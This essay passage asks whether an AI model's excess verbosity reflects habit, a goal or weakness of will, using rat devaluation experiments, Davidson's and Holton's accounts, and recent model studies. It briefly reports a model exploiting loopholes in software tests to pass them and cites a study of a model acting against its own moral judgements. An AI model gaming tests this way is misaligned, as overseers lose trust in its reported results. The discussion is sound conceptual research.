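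Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay on the same forum, agreed that training a model with reward doesn't by definition make it seek reward. He later added that he nonetheless thought various forms of reward-seeking were very likely, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which exploited loopholes in software tests. Turner considers that a different phenomenon, in which a model finds an unintended way to do well at a task without pursuing the reward signal itself. Long answers that raise a score would belong in the same category.

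Turner has dropped one of his original arguments, which assumed that a system wouldn't know about reward early in its training. A language model has already read about reward by then, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that prefers reward to finishing its task.

### How psychologists tell habits from goals

The same action can come from a habit, a goal or both, as *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out, so watching the action doesn't reveal its source. Psychologists separate the two with outcome devaluation. They train an animal to act for some outcome, make the outcome worthless, and see whether the animal keeps acting.

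Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for food (*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, 1981). They then made the rats ill after they ate that food, and later gave them the lever again. The rats pressed less, which suggests that they had been pressing because they wanted the food. In 1982 Adams found that the same treatment did not reduce pressing in rats with much more training. Many psychologists concluded that the sight of the lever had come to trigger the press, whether or not the rats still wanted the food.

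In this kind of test, the lever delivers no food. If it did, the rats could learn from the new experience to stop pressing it, and the result would no longer show why they had pressed it before.

Studies of people suggest that an assistant's extensive training is only weak evidence that its behaviour is habitual. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people by training them far longer than the task required.

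### Where a brevity request differs from devaluation

A brevity request resembles devaluation in some ways. The user says that extra text is worth little, and the assistant then answers without feedback on length. An assistant that wrote just as much as before would resemble a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Most assistants do write less, so their length isn't a fixed response to the question, but any remaining excess could still be habitual.

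The comparison fails, though, partly because the rat faces the same lever before and after devaluation, whereas a brevity request changes the prompt. If training has taught a model to follow "be brief" with a short answer, shortening could itself be a habit with a different trigger, so a shorter answer is not evidence of a goal.

A long answer to a request for brevity isn't good evidence of a habit either. The assistant learns from the request what the user values, but its own goal may not change. If it aims to leave the user fully informed, it still has a reason to write at length, just as a rat that never got ill from the food still has a reason to press the lever for it.

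Finally, pressing a lever and eating the food are separate events, so an experimenter can spoil the food without involving the lever. An assistant's extra sentences are both its action and the result the user receives, so it is hard to tell a model that they are worthless without also telling it to leave them out.

Schulz and Scheuber describe a closer equivalent, although they propose it for studying compulsive behaviour. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer, rewarding certain actions. They would then set the reward for an outcome to zero in a separate phase, or tell both copies that the outcome is now worthless, and test them without feedback.

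To adapt this to verbosity, researchers could reward background facts in an answer because a second program uses them in a later quiz. They would then tell both copies that the quiz has been cancelled, without mentioning length. If only the copy with more training kept adding the facts, that would point to a habit. Researchers would still need to support this result with experiments on the network itself, since Schulz and Scheuber warn that agents can solve simple tasks in many ways.

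### What a goal of being thorough would predict

An assistant with a goal should look for another way to reach it when the usual way is blocked. Suppose a user asks for a brief reply and the assistant can attach a file. An assistant with a goal of being thorough might write one sentence and put the details in the file. An assistant with a habit would be more likely to add its usual sentences to the reply anyway. An assistant that wanted length for its own sake would keep adding text after it had covered everything useful, and repeating itself would meet that goal as well as adding facts.

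The conversations about conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts* look a little like the first case, because the AI cut words more than claims when asked for short replies. But the same prompt told it to remain persuasive, so the goal may have come from the instructions rather than from training.

System prompts also make it harder to tell why an assistant is wordy in ordinary use. In its system prompt for Claude 3, Anthropic asked for thorough answers to complex questions. An assistant that writes too much after such a prompt may be weighing the developer's request against the user's.

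If the assistant failed to find another way, it could still have a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may fail repeatedly because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Researchers would first have to check that the assistant can use the attachment.

### Acting against one's better judgement

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard account of weakness of will in 1970. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets it out, a person is weak-willed in doing b if and only if

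- the person does b intentionally,
- the person believes that an alternative, a, is open to them, and
- the person judges that, all things considered, a would be better than b.

People often seem to intentionally do what they judge to be worse, but two plausible principles together imply that nobody does. The first is that if people judge a to be better than b, they want to do a more. The second is that if they want to do a more and believe they are free to do either, they will do a if they intentionally do either one.

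Davidson's solution distinguishes a judgment made "all things considered" from an outright conclusion. A detective may see that all the evidence so far points to one suspect without concluding that the suspect is guilty. Similarly, a person may see that all the reasons favour action a without concluding outright that a is better. The two principles apply only to the outright conclusion. The weak-willed person never concludes outright that a is better, which Davidson considers irrational but possible.

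Michael Bratman objected that some people do reach it. His example is Sam, who is drinking late at night before an early start. Sam says plainly that it would be best to stop, but keeps drinking.

To fit Davidson's account, an assistant would have to weigh accuracy, useful caveats and the user's request, judge that together they favour one sentence, know that it could write one sentence, and then intentionally write a page. Agreeing that one sentence would follow the request better isn't enough, because that judgement covers only one of the reasons. If the assistant stated flatly in its reasoning that one sentence was best, and then wrote a page, the case would be closer to Sam's.

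Richard Holton argued in 1999 for a rival account, in which weakness of will is a failure to keep a resolution, an intention people form to resist a temptation they expect. For Holton, someone who resolves on Monday to run on Tuesday but stays in out of laziness is weak-willed, even if they have persuaded themselves that resting is better. Under Davidson's account they aren't, because they no longer judge that running is better.

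An assistant would fit Holton's account of weakness of will if its reasoning included something like "I tend to add too much, so I'll stop after the first sentence", and it then kept writing for no good reason. A plan to write 50 words isn't quite a resolution, because it isn't made with the temptation to write more in mind. An assistant that dropped its plan because the question rested on a false belief would have changed its mind reasonably.

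Perhaps neither account matches how people ordinarily use the term "weakness of will". Holton and May tested this in *What in the world is weakness of will?* and concluded that several factors affect whether people apply the term.

A weak-willed answer can also be the better one. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, a chemistry student who believes she should finish her doctorate but quits on impulse. Quitting is the right choice because the subject doesn't suit her. Similarly, an assistant might judge that a one-sentence answer is best but then add a correction that the user needed.

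### Comparing a model's judgement with its answer

No one seems to have published an experiment in which researchers ask an assistant whether a short answer would be better and then check what it writes after a request for brevity. Studies of other behaviour come closer to this design.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared the moral judgements of OLMo-3, an open model, with its actions. The model took the action it had judged wrong in about 19% of scenarios, and in 58% when an operator explicitly ordered that action. The researchers had selected the scenarios partly by how the model acted in them, so 19% isn't a general rate. Some mismatches may also be due to chance, because a nearly undecided model can judge one way and act the other. Even so, the result shows that a model can act against its own judgement, as weakness of will requires.

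A gap between what a model recognises and what it does is weaker evidence of weakness of will. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on conversations with users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one action that clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. A model can recognise a crisis without judging that a reply naming the service would be better, so the gap doesn't show that Davidson's third condition was met, even though it looks like knowing what is better and doing something worse.

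In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model scored replies from 0 (far too terse) to 4 (severely over-verbose). It described its rule as treating extra context as over-verbose, and called this too strict. A model may therefore be stricter about length when it grades than when it writes, although this one wasn't grading answers it had written after being asked to be brief.

Researchers could give two identical copies of an assistant the same question and request for brevity. One copy would choose between a 20-word answer and a 100-word answer, while the other would write its own. If the first reliably chose the 20-word answer and the second usually wrote 100 words, the assistant's judgement about length would differ from its behaviour. Asking the second copy for exactly 20 words would then show whether it could have written the shorter answer. These tests still wouldn't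 show that the second copy judged the shorter answer to be better while it was writing, which Davidson's account of weakness of will requires.

### The sceptical reading

An assistant that replies "You're right, that was too long" may only be reproducing what people often write after a complaint, because it was trained on their text, rather than reporting a judgement. The philosopher R. M. Hare similarly held that a person who says "I know I ought to" and does otherwise may only be repeating what others would say.

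Schulz and Scheuber tested this kind of doubt about an earlier study, in which GPT-4 scored high on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after reading a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers how a person would score, and the models predicted the approximate size of both the rise and the fall. So we can't tell from GPT-4's answers whether it was in an anxiety-like state or only producing a likely continuation of the text, because both explanations predict the same scores.

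The same test would suit an assistant's remarks about the length of its answers. If other models could predict from the conversation alone that the assistant would call its answer too long, the remark would be poor evidence that it had judged a shorter answer to be better.

Sceptics are right that an assistant's text comes from output probabilities, but the assistant could still have a goal, just as a rat can have one though its behaviour comes from nerve cells. The test is whether assuming a goal helps to predict what the assistant does in new situations. It would help if the assistant moved details into an attachment when a user asked for brevity, and left them out once it learned that the user already had them. None of the studies discussed here reports anything like this for length. They show a tendency to write too much, which the sceptical reading explains with the fewest assumptions.
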